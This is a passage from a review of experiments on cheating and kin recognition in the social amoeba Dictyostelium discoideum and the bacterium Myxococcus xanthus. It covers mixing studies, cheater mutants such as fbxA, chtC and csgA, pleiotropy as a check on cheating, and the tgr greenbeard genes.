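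These experiments count spores from a whole plate, where the strains may not share fruiting bodies. Fiegna and Velicer picked bodies from two of their mixtures and tested which strains grew from them. In one mixture, every sampled body contained the strain they tested for, so the two strains evidently fruited together. In the other, all 40 bodies tested for the Ontario strain contained it, but only three of 40 tested for the Taiwanese strain did. Where strains mostly build separate bodies, a low spore count may reflect fighting between neighbouring groups more than competition within a group.

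Strains from different continents seldom meet in nature, so mixing neighbours is a better guide to what happens in soil. *A barrier to homologous recombination between sympatric strains* describes 78 isolates from a 16 cm by 16 cm square of ground in Tübingen, Germany. According to *The biogeography of kin discrimination across microbial neighbourhoods*, Vos and Velicer showed in 2009 that these isolates often harmed one another and belonged to at least 45 types that treated each other as strangers. On average, they harmed one another less than strains from distant places did.

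At a still smaller scale, the pattern can reverse. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* reports that isolates from the same fruiting body often help each other develop, though some harm each other. *Kin discrimination and outer membrane exchange in Myxococcus xanthus* notes that the minority strain in a mixture often suffers heavily or dies out, so the 50:50 mixtures that most studies use may miss what happens when a few cells arrive in another strain's territory.

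### When a larger share of spores is not an advantage

The best-known objection to the *D. discoideum* results is that researchers counted spores without measuring their quality. Wolf and colleagues mixed equal numbers of cells from strains collected in a small area of North Carolina and found a ranking much like those in earlier studies. They also measured how many spores each strain made, how large the spores were, and how many of them hatched and survived. Strains that made more spores made smaller ones (a genetic correlation of −0.72), and smaller spores survived less well (the correlation between size and survival was 0.86). Strains with a larger share of the spores in mixtures also had less viable spores (a correlation of −0.69).

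Wolf and colleagues multiplied each strain's share of the spores by the survival rate of those spores, and called the result realised social fitness. It was almost unrelated to how many spores a strain made. For example, a strain that makes 60% of the spores but hatches only half of them would end up level with a partner that makes 40% and hatches three-quarters. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the winners' cells may divide once more inside the slug without growing, which would give more and smaller spores. If so, the winner could have supplied its full share of the stalk.

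Wolf and colleagues still found that some strains had higher realised fitness than others, and they accept that this remaining variation should show which strains really gain. The objection also applies less to *M. xanthus*, because colony counts already exclude spores that fail to germinate. A trade-off later in the life cycle could still offset an advantage in either species.

A second objection concerns the amoebae that stay behind when the rest aggregate. They may starve, but if food returns soon they can start eating and dividing at once, while spores must first germinate. Noh and colleagues summarise a 2015 argument by Tarnita, Washburne and others that leaving more cells behind can hedge against an unpredictable food supply. Suppose strains A and B start with 100 cells each, A leaves 10 behind and B leaves 30, and both put a fifth of their aggregating cells into the stalk. A then makes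 72 spores and B makes 56, so A gets 56% of the spores without shirking. Where food returns quickly, B may do better overall. Strains that leave different numbers of cells behind could coexist because each does best under different conditions.

Both objections imply that a strain's share in one round of fruiting is a poor guide to its long-term success. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (Saxer, Brock and colleagues, 2010) reports results consistent with this. The team mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve replicate populations at high relatedness and twelve at low relatedness for ten rounds of fruiting. The same strain prevailed in all twelve high-relatedness populations, while three strains predominated at low relatedness. The team had expected low relatedness to let cheaters persist, but cheating did not account for the difference.

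### Inequality without genetic differences

Food can change which cells supply more of the spores, even when the cells are nearly identical. Liang, Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of prey quality through the life cycle of the social amoeba*, used one wild strain of *D. discoideum* and a copy of it that differed only in carrying a red fluorescent protein. They fed the two different bacteria, then mixed them in equal numbers. Amoebae raised on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which laboratories use because amoebae grow well on it, supplied fewer spores than amoebae raised on a *Pseudomonas* species. This was true of both the normal *Pseudomonas*, which resists being eaten, and a mutant that is easier to eat. But the spores of the *Pseudomonas*-fed amoebae hatched more slowly.

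Schaal and colleagues tested whether earlier food affects cheating in *M. xanthus* by growing strains on rich or poor medium before starving them. The medium did not change how many spores a strain made alone. They then mixed each of two laboratory defectors with the wild type, one defector cell to nine wild-type cells, in all four combinations of food history. Both defectors cheated when every cell had grown on rich food. The defector mentioned earlier did not cheat when only the wild type had grown on poor food, while the other cheated unless both strains in the mix had grown on poor food.

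Poor food also weakened exploitation between wild strains. The Californian strain clearly exploited the Indian one only when both were well fed. It still won every time, with the Indian strain making less than 0.01% of the spores in each mixture. Schaal and colleagues do not know the mechanism, but they suggest that poorly fed cells may release less of a signal that defectors depend on, or that defectors may respond to it less or develop more slowly. In the wild, *M. xanthus* eats many kinds of microbe, so tests on cells grown on rich medium may overstate how often cheating occurs.

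### Exploitation without selection for it

A strain can also evolve the ability to exploit others without being selected for it. Nair, Fiegna and Velicer (2018), in *Indirect evolution of social fitness inequalities and facultative social exploitation*, studied 136 populations of *M. xanthus* with nearly identical laboratory ancestors. Each population had spread over agar for 18 two-week cycles, with cells from the leading edge starting the next cycle. The populations never starved, fruited or met one another during this time, and only 59 could still build fruiting bodies afterwards.

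The researchers made 15 pairs from these strains, matching strains that produced similar numbers of spores alone, and mixed each pair in equal numbers. On average, the winners made more than ten times as many spores as the losers. The winners also made about four times as many as they did alone, while the losers made fewer. Because the winner was whichever strain made more spores, chance alone would produce some average advantage. But when Nair and colleagues repeated four of the pairings, each had the same winner as before. In those four pairs, both evolved strains also beat their ancestors.

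Mixing experiments paired fast-developing strains with slow ones to test the idea that a strain wins by developing sooner and getting more of the shared signals. The slower strain had the higher estimated fitness in 12 of the 15 pairs. The speed at which a strain develops on its own therefore does not explain these wins, though a strain might speed up or slow down when mixed with another.

*Testing the coordination hypothesis* used a similar approach in *D. discoideum*, with three lines descended from each of ten wild strains. The lines had evolved for 30 transfers without a social stage. Jahan and colleagues mixed each line with its own ancestor in equal numbers and measured the performance of the whole mixture rather than each line's share. The mixtures made more spores than the average of their two components. Their slugs travelled normally, but a smaller fraction of the spores came from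 slugs that had migrated towards light than in either component alone. Because the lines had never competed for spores, the researchers attribute this to mutations that had never been tested together. They regard the smaller fraction as a probable disadvantage, since a slug that reaches the soil surface can disperse its spores better.

In an earlier experiment, the same amoeba lines became worse at cheating during their time without fruiting, whereas Nair and colleagues' bacteria became better competitors under comparable conditions. Adapting to something other than fruiting can therefore raise or lower a strain's success in mixtures, and every strain taken from the wild has an unknown history of such adaptation.

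Even an apparent reaction to another strain can be a by-product of other traits. *A Simple Mechanism for Complex Social Behavior* studied a signal that makes *D. discoideum* cells become stalk. According to Nair and colleagues, the paper showed that differences in how much signal strains release and how strongly they respond to it are enough to change their spore shares in mixtures. For example, suppose that strain A releases twice as much signal as strain B but responds half as strongly. Alone, each strain puts 20% of its cells into the stalk. In an equal mixture, the signal is 1.5 times B's usual level, so A puts in 15% and B puts in 30%. A gets about 55% of the spores and makes more spores per cell than it does alone, although it cannot detect B.

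### Has anyone shown facultative cheating in M. xanthus?

Papers on the bacteria disagree about whether these strains are facultative cheaters. Fiegna and Velicer wrote in 2005 that their exploiting strains are, because they defect from cooperation only when mixed with certain partners. Nair and colleagues call the same pattern facultative social exploitation and reserve "cheating" for strains that make fewer spores alone than the partner they beat. Schaal and colleagues recognise no facultative cheater in the species. Velicer is an author of all three papers, so the difference partly reflects one laboratory tightening its definitions as it found other explanations for the same data.

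The dispute depends on how the exploiting strain gets its extra spores. It might hold back some contribution that it makes when alone, which would be cheating. Fiegna and Velicer themselves mention that it might instead kill its partner's cells and eat the remains before forming spores, which would make it closer to a predator. It might also respond strongly to a signal from its partner, as a strain in the signalling example might, and keep contributing normally. All three behaviours would give the same positive *C* and could give the same *W*.

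The stricter view has better support at present. The missing evidence is that a strain contributes less in a mixture than it does alone. This is hard to show in *M. xanthus* as long as nobody knows whether cells burst as a contribution to the group or simply because they lose to competitors. It is also hard to show in *D. discoideum*. Jahan and colleagues did not consider counting stalk cells feasible, and researchers often infer a strain's share of the stalk from its spores, so the objections of Wolf and of Tarnita apply again.

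### What mixing can show about adaptation

A mixing test can show which strain does better under the test conditions, but Schaal and colleagues caution that it cannot show whether that strain evolved to exploit others. Cheating would be an adaptation if earlier strains with the trait had left more descendants because they exploited partners. Nair and colleagues showed that exploitation can appear within a few months among strains with no such history. When two wild strains do unequally well together, they consider it a highly plausible default explanation that the exploitation evolved as a by-product. This explanation fits Fiegna and Velicer's strains from distant places especially well, since the Taiwanese strain is unlikely to have evolved to exploit a strain from India.

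*Developmental constraints enforce altruism* reports that about a quarter of natural *D. discoideum* aggregations contain more than one strain, which gives selection plenty of opportunity to shape how cells behave in mixtures. This does not show that selection has done so, but it makes adaptation a reasonable hypothesis to test in wild strains.

Mixing strains at several ratios can distinguish adaptation from some other explanations. In the signalling example, A puts more of its cells into the stalk as its share rises, from 10% when it is very rare to 20% when it is alone, which looks like strategic investment. But B puts in fewer as its share rises, from 40% when it is rare to 20% when it is alone, because its own cells release little signal. The model of Madgwick and colleagues predicts that both strains should invest more as their shares rise. If both do, a fixed difference in one signal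 cannot be the whole explanation, although some other unselected mechanism could be.

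## Experiments on cheater mutants and how they cheat

Two wild strains differ at many genes, so when one produces more of the spores in a mixture, researchers can seldom tell which difference is responsible. A laboratory mutant can differ from its parent at a single gene. If the mutant and its parent produce unequal numbers of spores when mixed, that gene is the likely cause, and researchers can study how losing it affects the cells during development.

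### The first cheater mutant in the amoeba

*Dictyostelium amoebae lacking an F-box protein form spores rather than stalk* (Ennis, Dao and colleagues, 2000) describes CheaterA, a mutant found in a search for *D. discoideum* mutants that preferentially form spores. Its broken gene is called *chtA* or *fbxA*. CheaterA is an obligate cheater because it makes few spores or none on its own. When mixed with otherwise identical wild-type cells, it mostly forms viable spores, leaving the wild-type cells to form the stalk.

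The *fbxA* gene is inactive in feeding cells and becomes active early in development. It codes for FbxA, an F-box protein, which is a type that usually helps to mark other proteins for destruction. Ennis, Dao and colleagues (2003) report in *Mutation of the Dictyostelium fbxA Gene Affects Cell-Fate Decisions and Spatial Patterning* that one of FbxA's targets is RegA, an enzyme that breaks down cAMP. A mutant without FbxA should therefore keep RegA for longer, which could alter its cAMP levels while its cells are becoming spore or stalk.

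The mutation also affects the wild-type partner. In the 2000 experiments, wild-type cells that had already switched on spore genes accumulated in the prestalk region, the front part of the slug that supplies the stalk. So the mutant seems to gain both by keeping its own cells out of the stalk and by causing more of its partner's cells to enter it.

The size of the mutant's advantage shows how much the second effect could matter. In an equal mix of 100 cells, if the mutant puts all of its cells into spores and its partner puts in the usual 80%, the mutant makes 50 spores and the partner 40, so the mutant has 56% of the total. If the partner also makes up the missing stalk, so that the body has its usual 20 stalk cells, the partner makes only 30 spores and the mutant's share rises to 62.5%. A larger share would mean that partner cells were failing to become spores for some other reason as well.

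Gilbert and colleagues measured an advantage about as large as the mutant would gain by avoiding the stalk. Ennis and colleagues found a larger one in 2000, so it remains uncertain how strongly the mutant affects its partner. Gilbert's team ruled out faster growth as another explanation for the mutant's advantage. They made ten paired comparisons of the two strains growing separately and found no significant difference in growth.

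The mutant gained at every frequency the team tested, up to 75% of the cells, but as its share rose, the bodies became fewer and more poorly formed, and they made far fewer spores. Gilbert and colleagues multiplied the mutant's advantage by the output of each mixture and calculated that the mutant cannot spread from rarity when relatedness is above about 0.25. They based this estimate on measured spore counts, though their formula gives the same threshold for a cheater that fails completely when alone. When they repeated the calculation with the larger advantage from the earlier study, the mutant still could not spread at the relatedness they had found in wild fruiting bodies.

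### Cheating through many different genes

Mutations in many genes besides *fbxA* can produce cheaters. In 2008 a genome-wide screen in *D. discoideum* found cheater mutations in well over 100 genes of many different types, around 1% of the amoeba's more than 10,000 genes. Many of the mutants cheated only in mixtures and cooperated normally when alone.

The figure leaves out cheaters like *fbxA* because the screen kept only mutants that could build fruiting bodies by themselves, according to *Cheating — and getting away with it*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis. It therefore covers only the type of cheater that high relatedness restrains least. The article adds that finding so many genes, in so many biological pathways, suggested that cheating might evolve easily and be hard to control fully. At least one gene that the cells use to recognise each other, *tgrB1*, also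 influences cheating.

The mutants do not all gain their extra spores in the same way. The *chtB* mutant, which makes about 60% of the spores in an equal mix with wild-type cells, acts on its partner's future spore cells. *A new social gene in Dictyostelium discoideum, chtB* reports an experiment in which wild-type cells carried a marker that stains any cell where a particular gene has been active. When these cells were mixed with the mutant, fewer of them switched on a spore gene at 16 and 20 hours, but the proportion that switched on a stalk gene did not change significantly. The missing spore cells may have developed late or died, or three replicates may have been too few to detect a small rise in stalk cells.

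### How the *chtC* mutant leaves stalk cells to its partner

The best-understood facultative cheater is *chtC*, one of the strongest in the 2008 screen. *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes two versions of the mutant, one missing nearly the whole gene and the other with foreign DNA inserted into it. Alone, both make as many spores as their parent and build normal-looking stalks. In an equal mix with the parent, each forms more than half of the spores.

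The insertion mutant cheats more strongly than the deletion mutant. When the two were mixed, it formed 60.7% of the spores, although with only three replicates that result was barely significant. If the insertion merely destroyed the gene, the two should behave alike. But the insertion mutant still makes abnormal messenger RNA from the gene, so the damaged gene may have a new effect as well as losing its original function.

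The researchers used the same kind of stain to follow two genes that become active in prestalk cells, *tagB* at about 8 hours of development and *ecmA* about four hours later. In normal slugs, the whole prestalk region stains for *tagB*. In the mutants, the front half of that region stained weakly, and some stained cells appeared among the future spores. Fewer than one in 10,000 normal spores carried the *tagB* stain, compared with about 1% to 2% of mutant spores. After the slugs had crawled for 48 hours, this rose to about 9% and 13% in the two mutants. Some mutant cells had therefore started to become stalk but became spores instead. They probably switched before *ecmA* became active, because the mutants had no more *ecmA*-stained spores than normal.

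The share of stained spores did not rise significantly when the mutants developed with wild-type cells, so the mutants do not seem to cheat by switching more often when a partner is present to build the stalk. The wild-type cells, however, behaved differently. In mixtures of one wild-type cell to four mutant cells, the wild-type cells gathered in the front half of the prestalk region. In equal mixtures, a larger share of the wild-type cells switched on *ecmA* than when they developed with other wild-type cells. The researchers suggest that the mutants leave a gap in the front of the slug and that wild-type cells fill it. When the mutants are alone, their own cells fill it and make a working stalk.

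If that is right, the *chtC* mutants should cheat only partners whose cells can fill the gap. The researchers tested this with two other mutants, one lacking *tagA* and one lacking *tagB*. Neither contributes to the front of the prestalk region when mixed with wild-type cells. When mixed with *chtC* mutants, the *tagB* mutant cells moved forward and more of them became prestalk, and the *chtC* mutants took more than their share of the spores. The *tagA* mutant cells did not move forward, and the *chtC* mutants did not cheat them.

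This explanation is still incomplete. Both *tag* mutants also leave the front of the slug to their partner when mixed with wild-type cells, but each ends up with about half of the spores. Leaving the front is evidently not enough to make a cheater, and the researchers have not identified what else *chtC* does. They argue that *chtC* acts earlier than *fbxA*. The *fbxA* mutant turns cells that were becoming spores into stalk, whereas *chtC* causes more of its partner's cells to become prestalk initially.

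### A bacterium that does not send the C-signal

In *M. xanthus*, the best-studied cheater mutant lacks *csgA*, a gene needed to make the C-signal, which cells pass to each other by contact. Biochemists have two explanations of how the gene produces the signal. In one, an enzyme cuts the CsgA protein at the cell surface and neighbours detect the fragment. In the other, CsgA is an enzyme that frees fatty molecules from the cell's inner membrane, and these molecules act as the signal. Both could be true, and in either case a *csgA* mutant does not send the signal but can still respond to it.

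Hoang and colleagues mixed the mutant with wild-type cells in five proportions and starved them under a thin layer of liquid. Some wild-type cells glowed green and some mutant cells glowed red. A microscope recorded the lowest 5 micrometres of the mounds, which grow to about 50 micrometres tall. Software sorted the cells into rods, spores and cells changing from one to the other.

| Wild-type cells per mutant cell | Mounds | Spores | When the mutant cheated |
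|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | normal | many | before and after mounds formed |
| 2 to 1 | normal | many | before and after mounds formed |
| 1 to 1 | normal | many | only while spores were forming |
| 1 to 2 | a few | very few | not at all |
| 1 to 4 | none | none | not at all |

In the three mixtures where the mutant cheated, the ratio of mutant to wild-type cells among the spores and changing cells was about four times the starting ratio. The mutant's share rose from 20% to about 50% in the 4-to-1 mixture, from 33% to about 67% in the 2-to-1 mixture, and from 50% to about 80% in the equal mixture. In the 1-to-2 mixture, the mutant made up a smaller share of the rods inside the few mounds than of the starting cells.

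The early and late gains have different causes. In the mixtures with more wild-type cells, the mutant was already over-represented at 18 hours, before most mounds had formed. At 24 hours, its share was about the same inside mounds, just outside them and far from any mound. If mutant rods had gained by moving into mounds more readily, they would have become scarcer elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues conclude that more of the mutant cells had survived.

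This fits how the mutant behaves alone, since its cells burst less during starvation than wild-type cells do. Whether the extra survival counts as shirking depends on whether bursting cells contribute to the group, which is unsettled.

The later gain came mostly between 30 and 36 hours. Mutant cells turned into spores at a higher rate than wild-type cells, while wild-type rods disappeared faster, either by bursting or by leaving the mounds. Hoang and colleagues do not know why the mutant forms spores so efficiently. The mutant responds to starvation and metabolizes fats differently from the wild type. A signal from wild-type cells may trigger spore formation in the mutant without restoring the rest of its development to normal.

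### Why results for equal mixtures differ so much

Earlier experiments with equal numbers of *csgA* mutant and wild-type cells gave very different results. Two studies, from 1978 and 1987, reported that the strains made about equal numbers of spores, which Hoang and colleagues would call rescue. Two later studies reported that the mutant made about 100 times and about 380 times as many spores as the wild type. The mutant's share of the spores was therefore about 50% in the first two studies and about 99% and 99.7% in the later two, compared with about 80% in the new experiment. On the *W* scale of Schaal and colleagues, these shares correspond to about 0, 2 and 2.6, compared with 0.6 in the new experiment.

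The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things at different times. Hoang's team counted cells that looked like spores at the bottom of a mound at 36 and 42 hours, and images from 72 and 96 hours looked similar. In the earlier tests, researchers counted spores later in development. If they counted colonies, as is usual, they would have missed wild-type spores that looked normal but could not germinate, and the mutant's advantage would have seemed much larger than under a microscope. Strains and culture conditions could also matter. The two studies that found equal numbers came from one research group and the two that found a large excess came from another, so differences in laboratory practice may explain part of the disagreement. In all the studies, wild-type cells restored the mutant's ability to make spores, but the size of its advantage is much less certain.

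### Why a short-range signal limits cheating

Hoang and colleagues argue that the C-signal restricts cheating because it works only at short range, so a mutant rod has to keep meeting wild-type rods to receive enough of it. Normally, two feedback loops strengthen the signal. As rods line up, they pass it on more efficiently, which causes more of them to line up. Receiving the signal also switches on genes that increase its production. Mutant rods cannot produce the signal, so too many of them weaken both loops and mounds do not form.

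Mutants can do very well even when they are rare. In one experiment that Hoang and colleagues cite, with 10,000 wild-type cells per mutant, the mutants joined mounds as successfully as the wild-type cells. They responded less strongly to the direction of the mound but made up for it by moving faster.

By contrast, a signal that spreads freely can reach cells that have no signalling neighbour. It reflects how many cells are nearby but not how they are arranged. Hoang and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured short-range signals partly because they are harder for cheaters to exploit. They extend the idea to animals, where defects in several short-range signals are common in cancers.

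The experiment supports the first part of this argument better than the rest. A *csgA* mutant stopped gaining when it outnumbered the wild type two to one, whereas the *fbxA* mutant still gained when it outnumbered its partner three to one. But Hoang and colleagues did not compare the C-signal with a signal that spreads freely, and they suggest testing a mutant defective in the A-signal in the same way. *M. xanthus* has kept the A-signal, so the risk of cheating has not been enough to eliminate signals of that type.

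The limit also protects cooperators less than it might seem to. If all bodies had the same mixture and the mutant's ratio rose fourfold each time, a population that started with 20% mutants would have about 50% after one round and 80% after two, at which point no mounds form. In an experiment that began with 1% mutants, the mutant's share rose in the first cycle, but it remained a minority for the next four. If it never outnumbered the wild type, something besides the failure of development in mixtures with too many mutants must have helped stop its spread.

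### Genes whose loss harms the cheater

Some mutations that should make a cell cheat also damage something else it needs. Biologists call the effect of one gene on several traits pleiotropy. Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation* that pleiotropy can protect cooperation, using the *D. discoideum* gene *dimA* as their example.

Cells need *dimA* to respond to DIF-1, a signal that causes them to become prestalk. Jahan and colleagues report that mutant cells without the gene move to the part of the slug where spores form, but most of them never mature into spores, for unknown reasons. The mutant therefore doesn't produce the extra spores that not responding to the signal should give it, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that it is at a disadvantage at any relatedness. The *fbxA* mutant, by contrast, is harmed mainly when its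 partners are also mutants, so high relatedness is needed to keep it from spreading.

In a second example, the mutants' success depends on where the amoebae live. The gene *csaA* codes for a protein that makes cells stick together during aggregation. In 2003 Queller and others reported that mutants without it cheated their parent strain on agar, the smooth jelly that laboratories use. Weaker adhesion perhaps lets the mutant cells slip towards the back of the slug, where spores form. On soil the mutants did badly because many failed to join an aggregate.

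Researchers already knew that agar can hide this defect. Ponte, Bracco and colleagues (1998), in *Detection of subtle phenotypes*, found that cells without the protein still aggregate and develop normally under usual laboratory conditions, and saw a difference only when they changed those conditions. This weakens any claim that a mutant cheats without a disadvantage to itself. *chtB* and *chtC* have no obvious disadvantage in the laboratory, but the *csaA* mutant would also have looked healthy on agar. The 2010 study of *chtC* suggests that the mutant may have a disadvantage in the wild that the study's tests missed.

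### Shorter stalks

Medina and colleagues measured how much cheaters harm the whole body by shortening its stalk. They mixed a wild strain of *D. discoideum* with EC2, an obligate cheater that had evolved from it in the laboratory, in seven proportions from no cheaters to only cheaters. They let the mixtures form fruiting bodies and measured the stalks of randomly chosen ones. On the fitted line, stalks with no cheaters were about 1.6 mm tall, and each extra 10% of cheaters at the start made them about 0.13 mm shorter. A body that began with half cheaters would have a stalk of about 0.9 mm. The slope was only slightly gentler when they left out bodies that failed to develop.

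The steady decline also suggests how EC2 cheats. A cheater might force its partner's cells into the stalk, or it might only keep its own cells out. A normal body needs about 20% of its cells for the stalk, so a cheater that fully forced its partner's cells into that role would not shorten the stalk until cheaters made up more than about 80% of the mixture. The stalks were already shorter in mixtures with few cheaters, so Medina and colleagues conclude that EC2 mainly changes what its own cells do. This seems to differ from how Ennis and colleagues described the *fbxA* mutant.

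A shorter stalk probably matters because spores spread by sticking to passing insects and other small animals. In an earlier experiment, fruit flies carried fewer spores from flattened bodies than from standing ones. Medina and colleagues did not test whether a 0.9 mm stalk disperses spores less well than a 1.6 mm one. Bodies with too little stalk can also collapse, and *Developmental constraints enforce altruism* reported that this happened more often when competing strains invested less in the stalk. EC2 never faced this problem while it evolved, because the experimenters transferred the fruiting bodies by hand.

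Medina and colleagues suggest that this disadvantage could make obligate cheating untenable even when relatedness is low. But a short stalk harms the spores of both strains in the same body, so, like the losses in the illustrative model, it works against the cheater only when some bodies contain more cheaters than others. A *dimA* mutation, by contrast, harms only the mutant cells, even in a body they share with normal cells.

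### Can mutation separate cheating from its cost?

In 2018 dos Santos, Ghoul and West argued that pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, cannot explain why cooperation lasts. In Jahan and colleagues' account of the argument, mutations will eventually separate a gene's linked effects, and a cheater without the harmful side effect can then spread. Many bacteria, for example, switch on a whole set of genes when they detect a signal that they are crowded. A mutant that ignores the signal may do badly because it misregulates all of those genes. But another mutation could alter the control region of a single gene, so that the cell stops making one shared product that takes resources to make and keeps everything else working.

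Jahan and colleagues accept this point for many genes and apply it to *csaA*. A mutant might keep making the adhesion protein while cells are aggregating and stop in the slug. It would then get into bodies on soil and still slip back among the spores.

It is harder to see how a mutation could remove an obligate cheater's disadvantage, because it would have to restore the ability to develop alone without removing the advantage in mixtures. Even so, one obligate cheater in *M. xanthus* recovered the ability to make spores during laboratory evolution. Tekinay, Ennis and colleagues (2003) also found, in *Genetic Interactions of the E3 Ubiquitin Ligase Component FbxA with Cyclic AMP*, that further mutations can restore spore formation in the *fbxA* mutant. A repaired strain threatens cooperation only if it still takes more than its share from its partners.

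Jahan and colleagues reply with the example of ageing, which a leading explanation attributes to genes that help an animal early in life and harm it later. If mutation could always separate such effects, evolution should have removed the harm and kept the benefit. They also cite models in which pleiotropy helps limit cancer in large animals, whose cell lines last for many generations. These cases show that linked effects can persist for a long time, but they give little evidence of how quickly mutation could separate the effects of a particular gene such as *dimA*.

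Their other reply allows the link to be temporary. Some kinds of cooperation give cooperators a net benefit only when cooperators are common, so a new cooperative gene may be unable to spread while it is rare. If the gene also has an unrelated benefit, that benefit can help it spread at first. Mutation might later separate the two effects, but by then cooperators may be common enough for cooperation to be beneficial by itself. On this account, pleiotropy helps explain how cooperation became established, and something else must maintain it afterwards.

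The mutants give the objection some support. Many of the cheaters in the 2008 screen develop normally alone, so cheating often occurs without developmental failure. Strassmann and Queller (2011), in *In the Light of Evolution*, and Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues, in *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, both treat pleiotropy as one check on cheating among several. Pleiotropy is probably most effective when the mutation harms the cheater in every kind of body, as with *dimA*, and when no single further mutation can remove that harm. Researchers could test the second condition by breeding large numbers of *dimA* mutants in mixtures with normal cells and looking for any that regain the ability to make spores while still ignoring DIF-1.

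## Experiments on how cells recognise and exclude strangers

A cheater can gain only if it gets into a body with cooperators. Pleiotropy limits what some cheaters gain once inside, but cells can also keep out strangers, which may include cheaters. In kin recognition, a cell uses a genetic marker to tell whether another cell is a close relative. In kin discrimination, it treats cells that are not close relatives worse, by avoiding, excluding or killing them. The amoebae mostly avoid strangers, while the bacteria often kill them.

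### Matching surface proteins in the amoeba

Aggregating *D. discoideum* cells carry two proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, in their outer membranes. TgrC1 on one cell binds to TgrB1 on its neighbour, which holds the cells together and sets off a response inside the neighbour. Both proteins differ greatly between strains, and only some versions bind each other well. Their genes lie side by side and share a control region, so a cell usually inherits them as a pair.

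*Polymorphic Members of the lag Gene Family Mediate Kin Discrimination in Dictyostelium* (Benabentos, Hirose and colleagues, 2009) linked these genes, then called *lagB1* and *lagC1*, to sorting. Cells without the genes separated from normal cells in mixtures. Deleting *lagD1*, a related gene that hardly varies between strains, had no such effect.

Researchers then removed both genes from the laboratory strain AX4 and inserted the pair from a wild strain, QS31. The new strain was otherwise identical to AX4, yet the two separated when mixed in equal numbers. Hirose, Benabentos and colleagues (2011), in *Self-recognition in social amoebae is mediated by allelic pairs of tiger genes*, concluded that a matching pair is necessary and sufficient for cells to recognise their own type, and that they do so through differences in stickiness. A cell with a mismatched pair develops about as badly as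 one that lacks one of the genes. A cell given two different matching pairs develops well and cooperates with both types, so a foreign pair does not cause rejection if the cell also has a matching one.

In nature, strains also differ at thousands of other genes. *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba* (Ostrowski, Katoh and colleagues, 2008) mixed strains from across most of the species' range and found that they excluded each other more the more their genomes differed. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues, 2017) found no such relationship among 20 strains from one place in North Carolina. Of the 207 pairs mixed, 167 sorted apart significantly, by 18% to 100%. Genetic distance across the whole genome barely predicted how much a pair would sort (a correlation of 0.09).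 Distance at the *tgr* genes was a much better predictor (0.49), though it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

The two results are compatible. Strains from distant places usually differ both at the *tgr* genes and across the rest of the genome, so genetic distance measured either way predicts sorting. Strains that live together seem to exchange genes often, which can give two otherwise dissimilar strains similar *tgr* genes. Gruenheit's team also made the Tgr proteins of four strains in bacteria and measured how tightly they bound. Binding strength correlated closely with how much the strains sorted.

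### The *tgr* genes as a greenbeard

W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker, lets them detect the marker in others, and makes them help whoever has it. Biologists now call such genes greenbeards, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene for a green beard. A greenbeard can spread among individuals who share almost no other genes, because only similarity at that gene matters in Hamilton's rule.

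One standard objection is that a marker that works should spread until every cell has it, and then it no longer distinguishes anyone. Another is that a mutant, called a "falsebeard", might keep the marker but stop helping. Gruenheit and colleagues argue that having many versions of the marker eases both problems. Among their 20 strains they found 18 versions of each *tgr* gene, and every strain had a unique combination. A falsebeard that copies one version can then exploit only the partners that match it.

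*The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) tested whether the *tgr* genes cause helping as well as sorting, which had been uncertain, by making the receptor TgrB1 more active and less active. The researchers first used a mutation that keeps TgrB1 active even when no TgrC1 binds to it. In an equal mix with normal cells, the mutants gathered at the front of the developing body, where the stalk forms, and the normal cells made about 24% more spores than they did alone. A second activating mutation raised the normal cells' spore production by about 33%.

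Altruism requires a loss to the helper, but the activated mutants did not make significantly fewer spores. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that the additional spores may come from cells that would otherwise have stayed outside the aggregate or become neither spore nor stalk. If so, the mutants help their partners, but it is unclear how much they lose.

Next, the researchers deleted *tgrB1*. Alone, these cells made fewer than 200,000 spores, an efficiency below 3%. In an equal mix with normal cells, they made about 1.4 million spores and mostly stayed out of the stalk, while the normal cells' spore production fell by 24%. The researchers call the mutant a partial cheater because it made no more than half of the spores in the mixture. By the criteria of Schaal and colleagues, it is a defector that exploits its partner but not a cheater, because it does not make more spores than its partner.

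A cell without TgrB1 still displays TgrC1, so it is close to a falsebeard. To find out whether its success depended on the marker, the team paired mutants and normal cells that carried the AX4 or the QS31 version of the genes:

| TgrC1 on the mutant | Normal partner's genes | Did the mutant exploit its partner? |
|---|---|---|
| AX4 | AX4 | yes |
| QS31 | QS31 | yes |
| QS31 | AX4 | no |
| AX4 | QS31 | no |
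| none | AX4 | no |

Each pairing had only three or four replicates, but the two versions gave the same pattern.

A cheater that arises by mutation inside a strain inherits that strain's markers, so the *tgr* genes give its relatives no way to exclude it. The markers protect only against cheaters from strains with different *tgr* genes. A strain depends on clonal bodies to limit cheaters that arise within it, because a mutant without TgrB1 makes almost no spores in a body made only of its own clones. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues think this is why researchers have not found such mutants among the wild strains they have sequenced.

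### Protection early in development

Ho, Hirose and colleagues (2013) found in *Kin Recognition Protects Cooperators against Cheaters* that cooperators escaped exploitation when their *tgr* genes differed from the cheater's. This protection weakened when the researchers disrupted the sorting of the two strains, so staying separate from the cheaters seems to protect the cooperators.

This protection covers only part of development. In *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating*, Ho and Shaulsky (2015) let strains develop separately, broke the structures into single cells at different times, mixed the cells in equal numbers and let them rebuild. Cells taken at 4 hours sorted by their *tgr* type and formed nearly clonal fingers. Cells taken at 16 hours did not sort. Four wild strains also sorted well at the start of starvation and mixed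 evenly after 16 hours. The activity of both *tgr* genes drops between 12 and 16 hours, which may explain the change.

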